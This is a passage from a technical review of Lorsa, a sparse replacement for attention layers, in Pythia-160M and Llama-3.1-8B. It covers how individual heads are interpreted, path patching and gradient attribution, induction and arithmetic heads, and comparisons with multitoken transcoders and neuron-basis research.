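This head seems to promote the idea of replacing something, in more than one language, but the list doesn't show when. The head might copy an earlier "replace" or respond to a phrase like "instead of", and its z patterns would help tell these apart. The logit lens is also less informative in early layers, where a head may mostly affect the prediction through later layers that read its output.

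### Why the head attends where it does

The remaining part of the head is its QK circuit. He and colleagues study it by removing one SAE feature at a time and recomputing the attention pattern. For the query side, they remove the feature from the token at which the head is active and recompute its query, leaving all the keys as they were. For the key side, they recompute the keys without the feature and leave the query unchanged. They measure the change in the pattern with the KL divergence:

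$$D_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A'_{ij}},$$

where $A'$ is the pattern after the removal. If the pattern doesn't change, $D_i$ is zero. Suppose that removing a key feature from the second token in the example makes its unnormalised weight seven times smaller. The attention weights go from 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.45. With the same values as before, head 1's activation would drop from 2.3 to 1.25.

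He and colleagues repeat this over a million tokens and score each feature by the largest divergence at any token where the head is active. This finds features that matter only occasionally, which is useful for a circuit that has to match many different words. But a feature that matters once in a million tokens can score as high as one that matters every time, so it is also important to check how often the effect occurs. The KL divergence also counts every shift of attention, including shifts between tokens that the head reads nothing from. The change in $z$ would be a better measure of the effect on this head.

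Removing features one at a time does not show which query feature matches which key feature. Neuronpedia addresses this for Qwen3-1.7B by listing the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to a head's attention, alongside the most important single features.

All heads in a QK group share one attention pattern, so even a good explanation of the pattern does not explain any single head. A reader looking at one head's attention map can easily mistake the group's behaviour for that head's own. OpenMOSS's software numbers heads that share a QK circuit consecutively, which makes the others quick to find so that their z patterns can be compared. Similarities probably come from the shared circuit, while differences must come from what each head reads and writes. He and colleagues say the sharing raises concerns about whether heads can be understood independently, though they consider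 their findings from z patterns positive so far.

### An induction head for "you"

He et al. illustrate the procedure with their "you" induction head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. Its $w_v$ aligns mainly with features that indicate the current token is "you" or "your". Its $w_o$ strongly activates a feature that promotes "you" as the next token, and the logit lens shows that it raises the logits of several versions of "you".

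The most important query-side features encode that the current token is a word such as "thank". The most important key-side features encode that the previous token was such a word and that the current token is "you".

Suppose a letter contains "thank you" and later "thank" again. As in ordinary induction, the query at the second "thank" matches the key at the first "you", and the head copies "you" forward. The z pattern at the second "thank" should therefore show a large contribution from the first "you".

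A reader can test this account on new sentences. If the letter had "thank them" instead, the head should stay inactive at the second "thank", because $w_v$ would read little from "them". If it had "ask you", the head should respond more weakly, because the key at "you" would no longer match "thank".

He and colleagues measure the effect of each feature only at tokens where this head is active, and there the head nearly always fetches "you". Their results therefore do not show that the QK circuit works only for "you". The same circuit might respond just as strongly to "them" after a matching word, with another head in the group copying it. Detecting this would require examining the other heads in the group.

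He and colleagues divided each Lorsa head's output among the original heads and found that this head's output comes almost equally from heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, written 5.0 and 5.7. Both take part in induction. In their measure of each original head's contribution to induction in general, head 5.0 scored 4.00, by far the highest of the model's 144 heads, and head 5.7 came third with 0.62. Head 5.0 is the obvious induction head, but someone who studied only that head would miss about half of what the model does here. Head 5.7 appears to matter much more for "you" than for induction as a whole, although the induction scores and the division of the output measure different things.

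### Automated interpretability scores

A few well-explained heads could be unrepresentative, so He and colleagues tested a larger sample by adapting a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons in 2023. The language model GPT-4o reads eight of the texts on which a head is most active, with the activation at every token, and summarises in one sentence what the head responds to. In a separate step, GPT-4o uses this sentence to predict each token's activation, as a whole number from 0 to 10, in four texts with very strong activations and four chosen at random. The score is higher when the predictions match the real activations more closely.

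He et al. ran a second version of the test on z patterns, in which GPT-4o predicts how much each earlier token contributes at a given token. For SAEs, they used direct feature attribution instead of the z pattern. They told GPT-4o not to list example words, which may make a head like the one for "you" harder to describe, but the same restriction applied to SAE features.

The results cover Lorsa layers for Pythia-160M and SAEs of the same size, with 100 heads or features in each group. Lorsa's average score was significantly higher in 6 of the 24 layer-by-layer comparisons and significantly lower in 3. The other 15 showed no significant difference. If the two methods were equally interpretable in every layer, about one of the 24 comparisons would be significant by chance, so some of the nine differences are probably real. The test may also have missed differences in the other 15 comparisons.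 With groups of 100, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and will often miss smaller ones.

This supports He and colleagues' claim that Lorsa is roughly on par with SAEs, which they kept in the 2026 version of their paper. The result is useful because Lorsa's task is harder.

The scores of individual heads deserve much less trust. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied how stable such scores are for SAE features, including features from Pythia-160M. When they repeated this kind of prediction test with different random examples, the runs essentially did not agree on which features scored well. The choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in the scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Averages were steadier, though the mean still ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections of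 text. Averages over 100 heads are therefore a reasonable basis for comparing Lorsa with SAEs, provided both use the same text. But noise in the individual scores makes real differences harder to detect, so the test may have missed real differences in some of the 15 ties.

A high score also doesn't show that a head captures something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as features from the trained models on a related test, in which a language model judges whether highlighted tokens fit an explanation. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing. A Lorsa layer trained on a random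 model would provide the same baseline for Lorsa heads. The z-pattern test might separate trained from random models better, since it also requires the explanation to predict which earlier tokens matter.

Scores fell in deeper layers for both Lorsa and SAEs. He and colleagues suggest that later heads and features may have more unrelated meanings, or that GPT-4o may struggle with patterns that span long stretches of text. To separate these explanations, one could check whether scores also fall for heads whose z patterns cover only the last few tokens.

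He and colleagues ran the test only on Pythia-160M, so it is no evidence of parity in the much larger layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A random baseline would be particularly important there, because Heap and colleagues found a smaller gap between trained and random models in larger models.

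## The heads found in Pythia and Llama

The methods so far are for working out what a given head does. Researchers often need to do the reverse and find the heads behind a particular behaviour, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry". He et al. searched for such heads with path patching, which removes one head at a time, and with a gradient-based score that takes less compute. They found other heads by reading examples.

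### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They replaced each head's output in turn with the one it produces on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. Every other attention head kept its original output, so the change could reach the prediction only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. They then measured how far the logit of "Mary" fell relative to that of "John".

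Patching three heads made the model favour "Mary" much less. These heads, called name movers, attend to earlier names and copy them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues tested which tokens each head would promote if it attended only to a given name. For over 95% of names, the name itself was among the top five tokens, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so patching them made the model favour "Mary" more. Backup heads start copying names only when the name movers are missing. If a researcher removes a name mover and lets everything after it respond, the backup heads partly compensate, and the name mover's effect looks smaller than it is. Path patching avoids this by holding the backup heads fixed.

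The final normalisation step can still hide some of the effect of removing a head. If several heads promote the same token, removing one reduces the norm of the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up the other heads' outputs.

He and colleagues use the same procedure for Lorsa heads, except that they remove a head's output instead of replacing it with another. They need to test only heads at the last token, because a head's output at an earlier token can affect the prediction only through another attention head. The method therefore misses heads that work through other heads. In ordinary induction, for example, the head that copies "Harry" onto the next token matters only because the induction head uses its output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found such heads in a second round by patching only the paths into the name movers' queries.

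### The gradient score

In Llama, 128 Lorsa heads are active at the last token in each of 32 layers, so testing all of them on one prompt takes 4,096 runs. The gradient score needs one forward and one backward pass. For a Lorsa head with activation $z$ and output direction $w_o$, it is

$$\text{score} = z\,(w_o \cdot \nabla \ell),$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the attention layer's output. It gives the rate at which the logit would rise if the output moved slightly in each direction. If a head has an activation of 2.3 and $w_o \cdot \nabla \ell$ is 0.4, the score is 0.92, and removing the head should lower the logit by about that much.

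The score comes from Anthropic's March 2024 research notes, which used it for SAE features. The researchers wanted to know which features lead a model to complete a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball". They took the gradient of the difference between the "basketball" and "golf" logits, so that features promoting sports in general would score low. He et al. also use logit differences for some prompts but use probability differences for others, which makes scores hard to compare between prompts.

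The estimate assumes that the logit keeps changing at the same rate until the head is completely removed. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in such estimates comes from nonlinear steps later in the network. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) attributes 80% of the error to four components. It therefore makes sense to rank the heads by their gradient scores and then use path patching on the highest-ranked ones.

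This doesn't help with an important head whose score is close to zero, since that head never reaches the shortlist. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that produce such false negatives. In one, a head's direct effect and its effect through later components nearly cancel, so a small error in either can make the head look unimportant. Zhang and Wang's correction takes one more backward pass and flags the estimates most likely to be wrong.

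Path patching and the gradient score can also give different results when both are accurate, because a gradient through the whole model includes effects that pass through later attention heads, and path patching leaves those effects out.

### Known heads in Pythia-160M

He and colleagues used these methods to look for Lorsa versions of attention heads that earlier researchers had described. They illustrate four, with the layer given before the dot:

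| Lorsa head | Family | What it attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3378 | Acronym | A parenthesis and the text before it | Predicts the abbreviation |
| 6.2814 | Succession | The previous number | Predicts the next number |
| 8.5963 | Copy suppression | The previous subject | Makes a repeat of the subject less likely |
| 10.4066 | Attention sink | The token that opens the text | Nothing specific to the text |

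The evidence for these heads is partly causal, because He and colleagues measured how each one changes the logits. But they chose prompts that should trigger the known behaviour, so the results don't show what the heads do in other text. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of prompts as part of any claim about what a component does, because the same component can behave very differently on other prompts.

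Gould and colleagues found a single original head in Pythia-1.4B that handled both succession and acronyms. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa has a separate head for each, in different layers. This suggests that Lorsa can separate functions that an original head combines, but these functions may already have been divided differently among the smaller model's original heads.

Because a Lorsa head writes along only one direction, it can't fully match some original heads. A name mover in GPT-2 small copies whichever name it attends to, but Lorsa would normally need separate heads to copy "Mary" and "John". He et al. list name movers among the families they recovered, but none appears among the four heads they illustrate or in their longer table of examples. The same limit applies to copy suppression and succession. A Lorsa head can suppress one subject or a group of similar ones, and it can promote "five"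 or numbers in general, but it can't promote a different successor for each token it attends to.

Attention sinks also look different in Lorsa. Original heads can attend to the opening token and write almost nothing, but a Lorsa head among the $K$ strongest always writes something. The opening token can't attend to any other token, so its vector is the same in every text that starts with it. A Lorsa head that attends only to this token therefore always writes the same vector. Such heads probably reproduce the small, nearly constant vectors that the original heads write when they attend to the opening token.

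### How induction splits up

He and colleagues also list 20 Pythia heads with short labels. Five are induction heads. Layer 5 has one for "ve" and one for last names, layer 7 has one for abbreviations, and layer 9 has one for words after "and" or "with" and one for Italian. The "you" head is also an induction head. Each handles only some of the cases that an original induction head covers.

A Lorsa layer can't have a separate head for every token, because Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than the number of heads in a layer. Some heads therefore have to cover groups of tokens, as the last-name head does. At the second "Harry", this head can make last names more likely, but it can't favour "Potter" over "Smith", so other heads presumably have to do that.

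The labels come from automated interpretation of examples, not from experiments. He and colleagues chose the 20 heads, which they call representative, from those that were interpretable, so the list doesn't show how common such heads are. Other labels include "public static" in Java code, Russian words, Apple products, and years of birth and death. Three heads in layer 6 have the same label, abbreviations in parentheses. They may handle different letters or subjects, or training may have split one function among them, but the label is too coarse to show which.

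It is uncertain whether the layer 7 head labeled an induction head is one. On He and colleagues' path-patching measure of induction, the highest-scoring original head in layer 7 reaches only 0.18, compared with 4.00 for head 5.0. A head that performs induction only for abbreviations could matter on text that repeats them and still have little effect on a general test. The label could also be wrong, and path patching on texts with repeated abbreviations would help settle this.

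Lorsa's induction heads may be labeled correctly and still match more of the context than their labels suggest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found the standard account of induction incomplete when they tested it in a two-layer model without MLP layers, on 100,000 samples of web text. In this account, the query and value depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key depends only on the head that copies the previous token. When they kept these paths and replaced the input to all the others with unrelated text, the account explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding what the first-layer heads write about the same few tokens raised this to 49%. Information from further back also mattered, so matching a single previous token was not enough.

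### Subtoken induction heads

The version of the paper published at ICLR reports a new type of head, which He and colleagues call subtoken induction heads because they work with characters inside a token. In one example, a text contains " Marion" as a single token, including the leading space. When the model later reaches the token "M", the head predicts "arion".

This happens because a tokenizer can split the same name differently depending on what comes before it. After a space, "Marion" is one token, but after an opening quotation mark, for instance, it may become "M" and "arion". Ordinary induction doesn't work here, because neither "M" nor "arion" has appeared as a token before. The head has to use the spelling of " Marion". Its QK circuit probably matches "M" with an earlier token that begins with M, and its OV circuit then reads that token's ending.

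In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, by comparison, a text begins with "Nathan" and later reaches "N". GPT-2 splits the first "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", so ordinary induction is enough to predict "athan". Feucht and colleagues found concept-level heads that work on larger units, copying whole words.

Standard tests for induction are likely to miss subtoken heads. These tests repeat random tokens exactly, so they never include a word that the tokenizer has split two different ways.

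The "Marion" example shows what a head does in one text, which is weaker evidence than a test on many names. A researcher could collect names that are single tokens after a space but split elsewhere, and compare texts that mention them with texts that mention other names beginning with the same letter. If the earlier name were " Martin", a head that writes "arion" should stay inactive at "M", and removing it should make no difference. Without this comparison, it's hard to rule out that "arion" is simply a common continuation of "M".

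### Arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B

He and colleagues found another family of heads with prompts such as "36+62=". For each head, they plotted its activation at the equals sign for all combinations of two numbers on a 100 by 100 grid. For this sum, they show six heads, three for each number:

| Lorsa head | Number it responds to | Active range in the plot | Description from z patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
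| 16.20791 | First | 27 to 43 | Near 30 |
| 16.20931 | First | Last digit 4, 5 or 6 | Ends in 4 or 6 |
| 16.20947 | First | Last digit 6, 7 or 8 | Ends in 7, sometimes 6 |
| 15.3646 | Second | Last digit 2 | Ends in 2 |
| 15.3813 | Second | 55 to 99 | From 50 to 99 |
| 15.4001 | Second | 38 to 63 | Near 50 |

Together, the six heads bring enough information to the equals sign to identify both numbers, though no head identifies a number on its own. For the first number, only 36 lies between 27 and 43 and has a last digit in both the 4 to 6 and 6 to 8 ranges. For the second, the two ranges overlap from 55 to 63, and the only number there that ends in 2 is 62. The heads don't add the two numbers, so later parts of the model still have to produce 98.

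Identifying 62 depends on where the ranges end. In the plots, head 15.3813 starts at 55, which rules out 52. But according to the z patterns, this head is active from 50 and head 15.4001 is active near 50, so 52 would fit as well as 62. Treating each head as on or off is also a simplification, because activations vary in strength and later layers could use this variation to separate numbers that the ranges alone do not.

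He and colleagues note that earlier research on individual neurons also found that models do arithmetic by combining many unrelated rules of thumb. They also found SAE features that respond to similar sets of numbers.

Several heads in layer 15 respond to different numbers depending on the operation:

| Lorsa head | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3646 | Second number ends in 2 | Smaller number ends in 2 | Second number is 2 or 12 | Second number is 2 |
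| 15.3648 | Second number ends in 4 | Smaller number ends in 4 | Second number is 4, 24 or 40 | Second number is 4 |
| 15.2668 | No clear relation | No clear relation | Second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60 | Second number is around 3 or 30 |
| 15.2770 | No clear relation | No clear relation | Second number is around 62 or its multiples | Second number is around 62 or its multiples |
| 15.2945 | No clear relation | No clear relation | Second number is 7, 11 or a multiple | Second number is 7, 11 or a multiple |

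The description "second number ends in 2" fits head 15.3646 only in addition. In subtraction, the head responds to the smaller number, which is second in 88−62 and first in 62−88. In multiplication, it responds to 2 and 12 but not to 62.

He and colleagues call these heads arithmetic-specific, but some of the heads' top activations come from ordinary text with numbers in it. For head 15.3648, one comes from a description of a football team's 4-4-2 formation. This head may fetch the number 4 in many contexts, not only in arithmetic.

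Path patching provides causal evidence that the heads influence the answers. The evidence for what each head represents is correlational but fairly systematic, because the plots cover 10,000 sums instead of a few chosen examples. However, the six heads shown for "36+62=" were selected from many more, since 128 are active in each layer at the equals sign.

Removing heads one at a time would test whether the model combines them as described. Without head 16.20931, the other two heads for the first number narrow it only to 27, 28, 36, 37 or 38. If the model relies on this combination, removing head 16.20931 should make 89, 90, 99 and 100 more likely relative to 98, while removing the head for an unrelated last digit should not have this effect.

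### Topic heads

He and colleagues found some Lorsa heads in Llama that attend to words on a single topic from nearly every later token. In one z pattern, words related to the presidency keep contributing to a head's activation long after they appear. Other heads do this for alcohol addiction, dynamical systems, medication instructions and terms of service. These contributions can span at most 1,024 tokens, the length of a training text.

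He and colleagues hypothesize that these heads act as "thematic anchors", which keep a topic available so that the model continues to choose suitable words and sentence structures. They present the heads as a result of path patching, but describe finding them by manual inspection and don't report measuring their effect on predictions. Their evidence comes from reading selected examples, which shows where the heads get their information but not how the model uses it.

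The presidency head, for instance, could mostly reproduce information that an earlier layer has already spread across the tokens. He et al. think that topic heads are closely related to SAE features that stay active over many consecutive tokens. If the residual stream already contains the topic at every token, removing the head may change little.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher could remove the presidency head throughout long articles about presidents and measure the change in probability of related words that appear much later. The effect on any one token could be small, so the test should average over many texts and compare the result with removing an equally active head for another topic. It should also include articles that change subject halfway through. A useful topic head would have to weaken as the subject changes, because otherwise it would keep making words about the old topic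 more likely.

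## Whether the heads are real units of the original model

A Lorsa head can have a clear function without matching anything inside the original model, because training evaluates only the heads' combined output. He et al. nevertheless hope that each head is an attention unit the original model uses. Their main evidence is a comparison of Lorsa heads with the original heads. Anthropic's experiments with a different sparse model of attention provide further evidence, not all of it favourable to Lorsa's design.

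### Tracing Lorsa heads back to original heads

If attention superposition is real, some Lorsa heads should each do work that the original layer divides among several heads. To count them, He and colleagues use oblique projection, the method they used to assign the "you" induction head to original heads 5.0 and 5.7.

At a given token, let $u_h = z^h w_o^h$ be the vector that Lorsa head $h$ writes, and let $o_m$ be the vector that original head $m$ writes. The method expresses each original head's output as a weighted sum of the Lorsa outputs:

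$$o_m \approx \sum_h c_{mh}\, u_h .$$

The coefficient $c_{mh}$ is the contribution of original head $m$ to Lorsa head $h$. Summing the left side over all original heads gives the original layer's output, which is close to Lorsa's output $\sum_h u_h$, so the contributions to any one Lorsa head add up to about one.

Suppose two Lorsa heads write $u_1 = (2, 0)$ and $u_2 = (1, 1)$, and two original heads write $o_A = (2, 1)$ and $o_B = (1, 0)$. Then $o_A = 0.5\,u_1 + u_2$ and $o_B = 0.5\,u_1$, so half of Lorsa head 1's output comes from A and half from B, while all of Lorsa head 2's output comes from A. Perpendicular projection onto $u_2$ would instead attribute $1.5\,u_2$ to A and $0.5\,u_2$ to B, a total of $2\,u_2$, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ are not perpendicular.

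He and colleagues also project in the other direction, from each Lorsa head onto the original heads, and average their results over more than a million tokens. For every Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, they then find the smallest number of original heads that together contribute more than 90%:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | About a half |
| 2 | About a quarter |
| 3 | About an eighth |
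| More than 3 | About an eighth |

There was no clear trend across layers. The count would be 11 if all 12 original heads contributed equally, so most Lorsa heads draw on only a small part of the layer.

By this count, about half of the Lorsa heads combine several original heads. In the main text of the same preprint, He and colleagues give the proportion as about 25% and cite this analysis for it. The lower figure may cover only heads that need exactly two original heads, or only those that need three or more. In the abstract of the ICLR version, they mention the comparison with original heads but give no number, and a machine-written summary of that version repeats the 25%. One half is the better figure to use because it follows from the full distribution and a stated definition.

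The number of original heads counted for each Lorsa head is still sensitive to the 90% threshold. A Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head and 10% from another counts as needing two.

A more serious limitation is that oblique projection compares only what the heads write, not which tokens they attend to. Suppose one original head promotes "you" by induction and another promotes it after "thank", whether or not "thank you" has appeared before. Both would contribute to a Lorsa head that writes "you", so Lorsa would have merged two units with different functions instead of recovering one.

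Two original heads may also do the same job independently. Luger and colleagues would not count this as superposition. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in several heads taken together. The "you" head probably doesn't qualify, because heads 5.0 and 5.7 both perform induction on their own.

### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues tested superposition by removing a sparse model's ability to combine heads. For this test, they trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. They present their findings as preliminary.

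Each feature in a multitoken transcoder first computes a strength at every token, much as an SAE feature does. It then moves these strengths between tokens using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_m c_m A^m_{ij} \Big)\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{enc}} \cdot x_j + b) .$$

Finally, the feature writes $a_i$ times its output direction. The weights $c_m$, which Jermyn and colleagues call the head loading vector, are the same for every text. The mixture can also include a pattern in which each token attends only to itself.

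The weights in a mixture can be negative, which allows features that a single Lorsa head could not reproduce. One common kind of feature subtracts the strength at the previous token from the strength at the current one, so it responds to changes between neighbouring tokens. Lorsa would need two heads with opposite output directions to reproduce it. Jermyn and colleagues compare such features to edge detectors in vision but don't know what the features are for.

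Many of the other features were easier to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features drew mainly on heads that the researchers already knew were induction heads.

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one original head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. These results made the researchers moderately more confident in attention superposition.

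Some of this gap could come from redundancy. If two induction heads both copy "you" at the same token, the ordinary version can represent this with one feature, while the single-head version needs two. The number of active features would double even if each original head were fully interpretable on its own. Redundancy does not as easily explain why the single-head features were harder to interpret, so that finding is more useful than the feature count.

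The size of the gap fits reasonably well with what He and colleagues found. If every Lorsa head in Pythia were split into one piece for each original head it needs, the proportions above imply an average of at least 1.9 pieces per Lorsa head. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and the average gives rarely active heads as much weight as frequently active ones.

### Where information moves and what moves

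A Lorsa head ties a rule for which tokens to attend to to a direction to read and a direction to write. The original model might instead have one set of features and a separate set of routes between tokens, with any feature able to take any route. Jermyn and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out.

In the first, they took ordinary SAE features and, for each text, moved each feature through the original head that moved it most. The features of the multitoken transcoder looked somewhat cleaner, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that the two are coupled. Each method had an advantage, since the SAE features could switch heads from text to text and the transcoder's features could combine several heads.

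The second comparison gave clearer results. Jermyn and colleagues trained an encoder purely as part of an SAE, so that attention didn't influence which features it learned. They then trained another decoder to move these features, each through a single original head. This did slightly better than a single-head multitoken transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise did about as well or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret, and often attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings.

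These results favour learning both parts together, as Lorsa does, but they also make Lorsa's shared QK circuits look less natural. If what a unit moves depends on where it attends, 64 heads that move different things should often need different attention patterns.

### Units that span two layers

A Lorsa layer replaces one attention layer, so it cannot represent a unit that the model implements across two layers. If layers 4 and 10 each did half of a job, the job would appear as two separate Lorsa heads, and nothing in either layer would connect them.

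Jermyn and colleagues looked for such units with SAEs on value vectors, which hold the information that attention heads can copy. They chose layers 4 and 10 of their 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on the values from both layers and a separate SAE on each layer. To reach the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower.

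Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence of cross-layer representations, but they combined the errors of the two single-layer SAEs by adding them and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. Two SAEs with errors of 0.3 each would then have a combined error of 0.42, although their average is 0.3. Unless the normalisation compensates for this, the method makes separate SAEs look worse than they are.

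Part of the saving also has a simpler explanation. The residual stream carries information from layer 4 to layer 10, so "the current token is Harry" may be present in the values of both layers, and a joint SAE can represent it once. This shows that the layers have access to the same information, but not that they move it for the same purpose. A stronger test would use the heads' outputs. Jermyn and colleagues found that cross-layer SAEs on attention outputs, combined with cross-layer transcoders, gave a better trade-off between error and the number of active features, though they describe the improvement as only some evidence.

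He and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss units of this kind and suggest that a cross-layer version of Lorsa might be feasible.

### How many directions a unit writes

Even within a single layer, a unit may write in more than one direction. The main experimental evidence is that multitoken transcoder features form clusters with nearly identical mixtures. Features in a cluster share an attention pattern, so they differ only in what they move. A cluster could therefore be a single unit that writes in many directions, which the transcoder splits because each feature can write in only one.

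Jermyn and colleagues thought they might find many small clusters for skip-trigrams, which need one output direction, and a few large ones for induction, which needs many. They sorted the mixtures with k-means, which divides vectors into a chosen number of clusters. Across a wide range of cluster counts, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of two groups. Since single-layer training might have blurred the clusters, they repeated the analysis on the SAE for layers 4 and 10 and got a very similar result. If the clusters are units, some need only one output direction, but many need more.

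However, the clusters may not be units. All features that use the same single original head have the same mixture, even if they are otherwise unrelated. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one head handles years, long words and line breaks, so features for all three would fall in one cluster. Cluster sizes could therefore make units look larger than they are.

Luger and colleagues object to rank-one outputs for a different reason, which is that Lorsa, multitoken transcoders and attention-output SAEs all split copying and succession into many features, when each might be easier to understand as a single behaviour. For example, "copy whatever came next last time" is a complete rule for induction, while a list of Lorsa heads for "you", "ve" and last names is longer and covers only some cases.

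The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions may be another example. Luger and colleagues found that its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. The features that its QK circuit matches in multiple-choice questions differ from those in sentiment classification. But the head's key matrix maps several nearly perpendicular features for relevant content to similar keys, so the head may treat them all alike. Luger and colleagues suspect that it has one general job, which would probably need many dimensions. They think most units might need only two to six dimensions, but some might need nearly the full width of a head.

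One could test whether a set of Lorsa heads belongs to a larger unit by looking for a single rule that maps what each head reads to what it writes. For heads that copy tokens, the rule would map "the current token is X" to "the next token will be X". A researcher could fit a matrix $M$ so that $M w_v \approx w_o$ for half of the induction heads in a layer, where $w_v$ is the direction a head reads and $w_o$ is the direction it writes, and then test $M$ on the other half. If $M$ also predicted the output directions of those heads, a single matrix would describe the behaviour better than a list of heads.

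### What sharing a QK circuit does to a head

He et al. argue that the members of a QK group should count as separate heads because they often have distinct functions. But copying "you" and copying "them" are also distinct functions, and one copying rule could produce both. In some groups, the heads have no clear relation. Those heads probably are separate units, but then they share an attention pattern only to save memory, not because of anything in the original model.

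Sharing can also make a head depend on text unrelated to its function. Suppose the "you" head is in the same group as a head that copies dates. In one text, the shared pattern gives 80% of its weight to an earlier "you", where the "you" head's value is 5, so its activation is 4. Before the softmax divides by the total, "you" has a weight of 4 and all other tokens together have a weight of 1. If the text also contained a date that the QK circuit matched equally well, the date would add another 4, reducing the share of "you" to 4/9 and the activation to 2.2.

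The z pattern would show none of this, because the "you" head reads nothing from the date and its whole activation still appears to come from "you". He et al. admit that sharing puts the heads' independence in doubt, and clean z patterns are not enough to remove it.

The drop would not necessarily be a flaw in Lorsa, because the original heads have the same kind of competition. To test this, a researcher could add the date to both layers' inputs and measure how much each writes in the "you" direction. If the original layer's output barely changed while the Lorsa head's activation fell by almost half, the sharing would be the cause of the dependence on dates.

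### Similar doubts about transcoders

Research on MLP layers gives another reason for caution. Several studies from 2026 challenge the view that individual neurons are too hard to interpret, which helped make transcoders popular. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons.

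The study calls a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features made up a minority of the features but a large share of the activations in later layers. In Google's Gemma models, the share of late-layer activations from neuron features rose from 58% at one billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion.

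Other features had a weaker connection to the original MLP layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes to the input affect the output. The Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached about the same value, while all the other features together reached only 0.05.

Most features also differed between training runs. Two transcoders with 32,000 features that differed only in their random seed shared about 9,800 features, 7,600 of which matched neurons. With a million features, they shared only 22,000. In top-K transcoders, the features that did not match neurons also tended to stay close to their random starting directions. This is relevant to Lorsa, which also uses a top-K rule.

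Transcoders find things that neurons miss. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in the text where that feature was most active, while almost no neurons did. But the researchers are unsure whether the original model represents such features.

Other work supports using neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own components are its interpretable parts. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

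The evidence on sparsity is less favourable in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

### The same test for attention

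Nobody can simply repeat the neuron test on Lorsa, because an original head in Pythia has 64 value dimensions and no single direction to match. But a researcher could compare each Lorsa head with a whole original head. The first step is to pass the Lorsa head's reading direction through original head $m$ and check whether the result points in the Lorsa head's writing direction:

$$\cos\big(W_{OV}^m\, w_v,\; w_o\big) .$$

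The second measure compares the two heads' attention patterns at tokens where the Lorsa head is active. A Lorsa head that matches the same original head on both measures is probably part of it. If no single head matches, the researcher could try weighted combinations of original heads, using the same weights for the patterns and the OV matrices. A Lorsa head that no small combination can match is more likely to be a product of Lorsa's training. Unlike oblique projection, this test checks which tokens the heads attend to as well as what they write.

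With the starting weights that OpenMOSS recommends, each Lorsa head matches an original head perfectly before any training, so a good match afterwards could be left over from the start. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that 92% of a transcoder's features resembled a neuron after training when they started at neuron directions, compared with 11% when they started at random. The test on Lorsa therefore needs layers with random starting weights.

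Comparing derivatives is easier for attention than for MLP layers, if the attention patterns are held fixed. The effect of token $j$ on the output at token $i$ is then a matrix for each layer:

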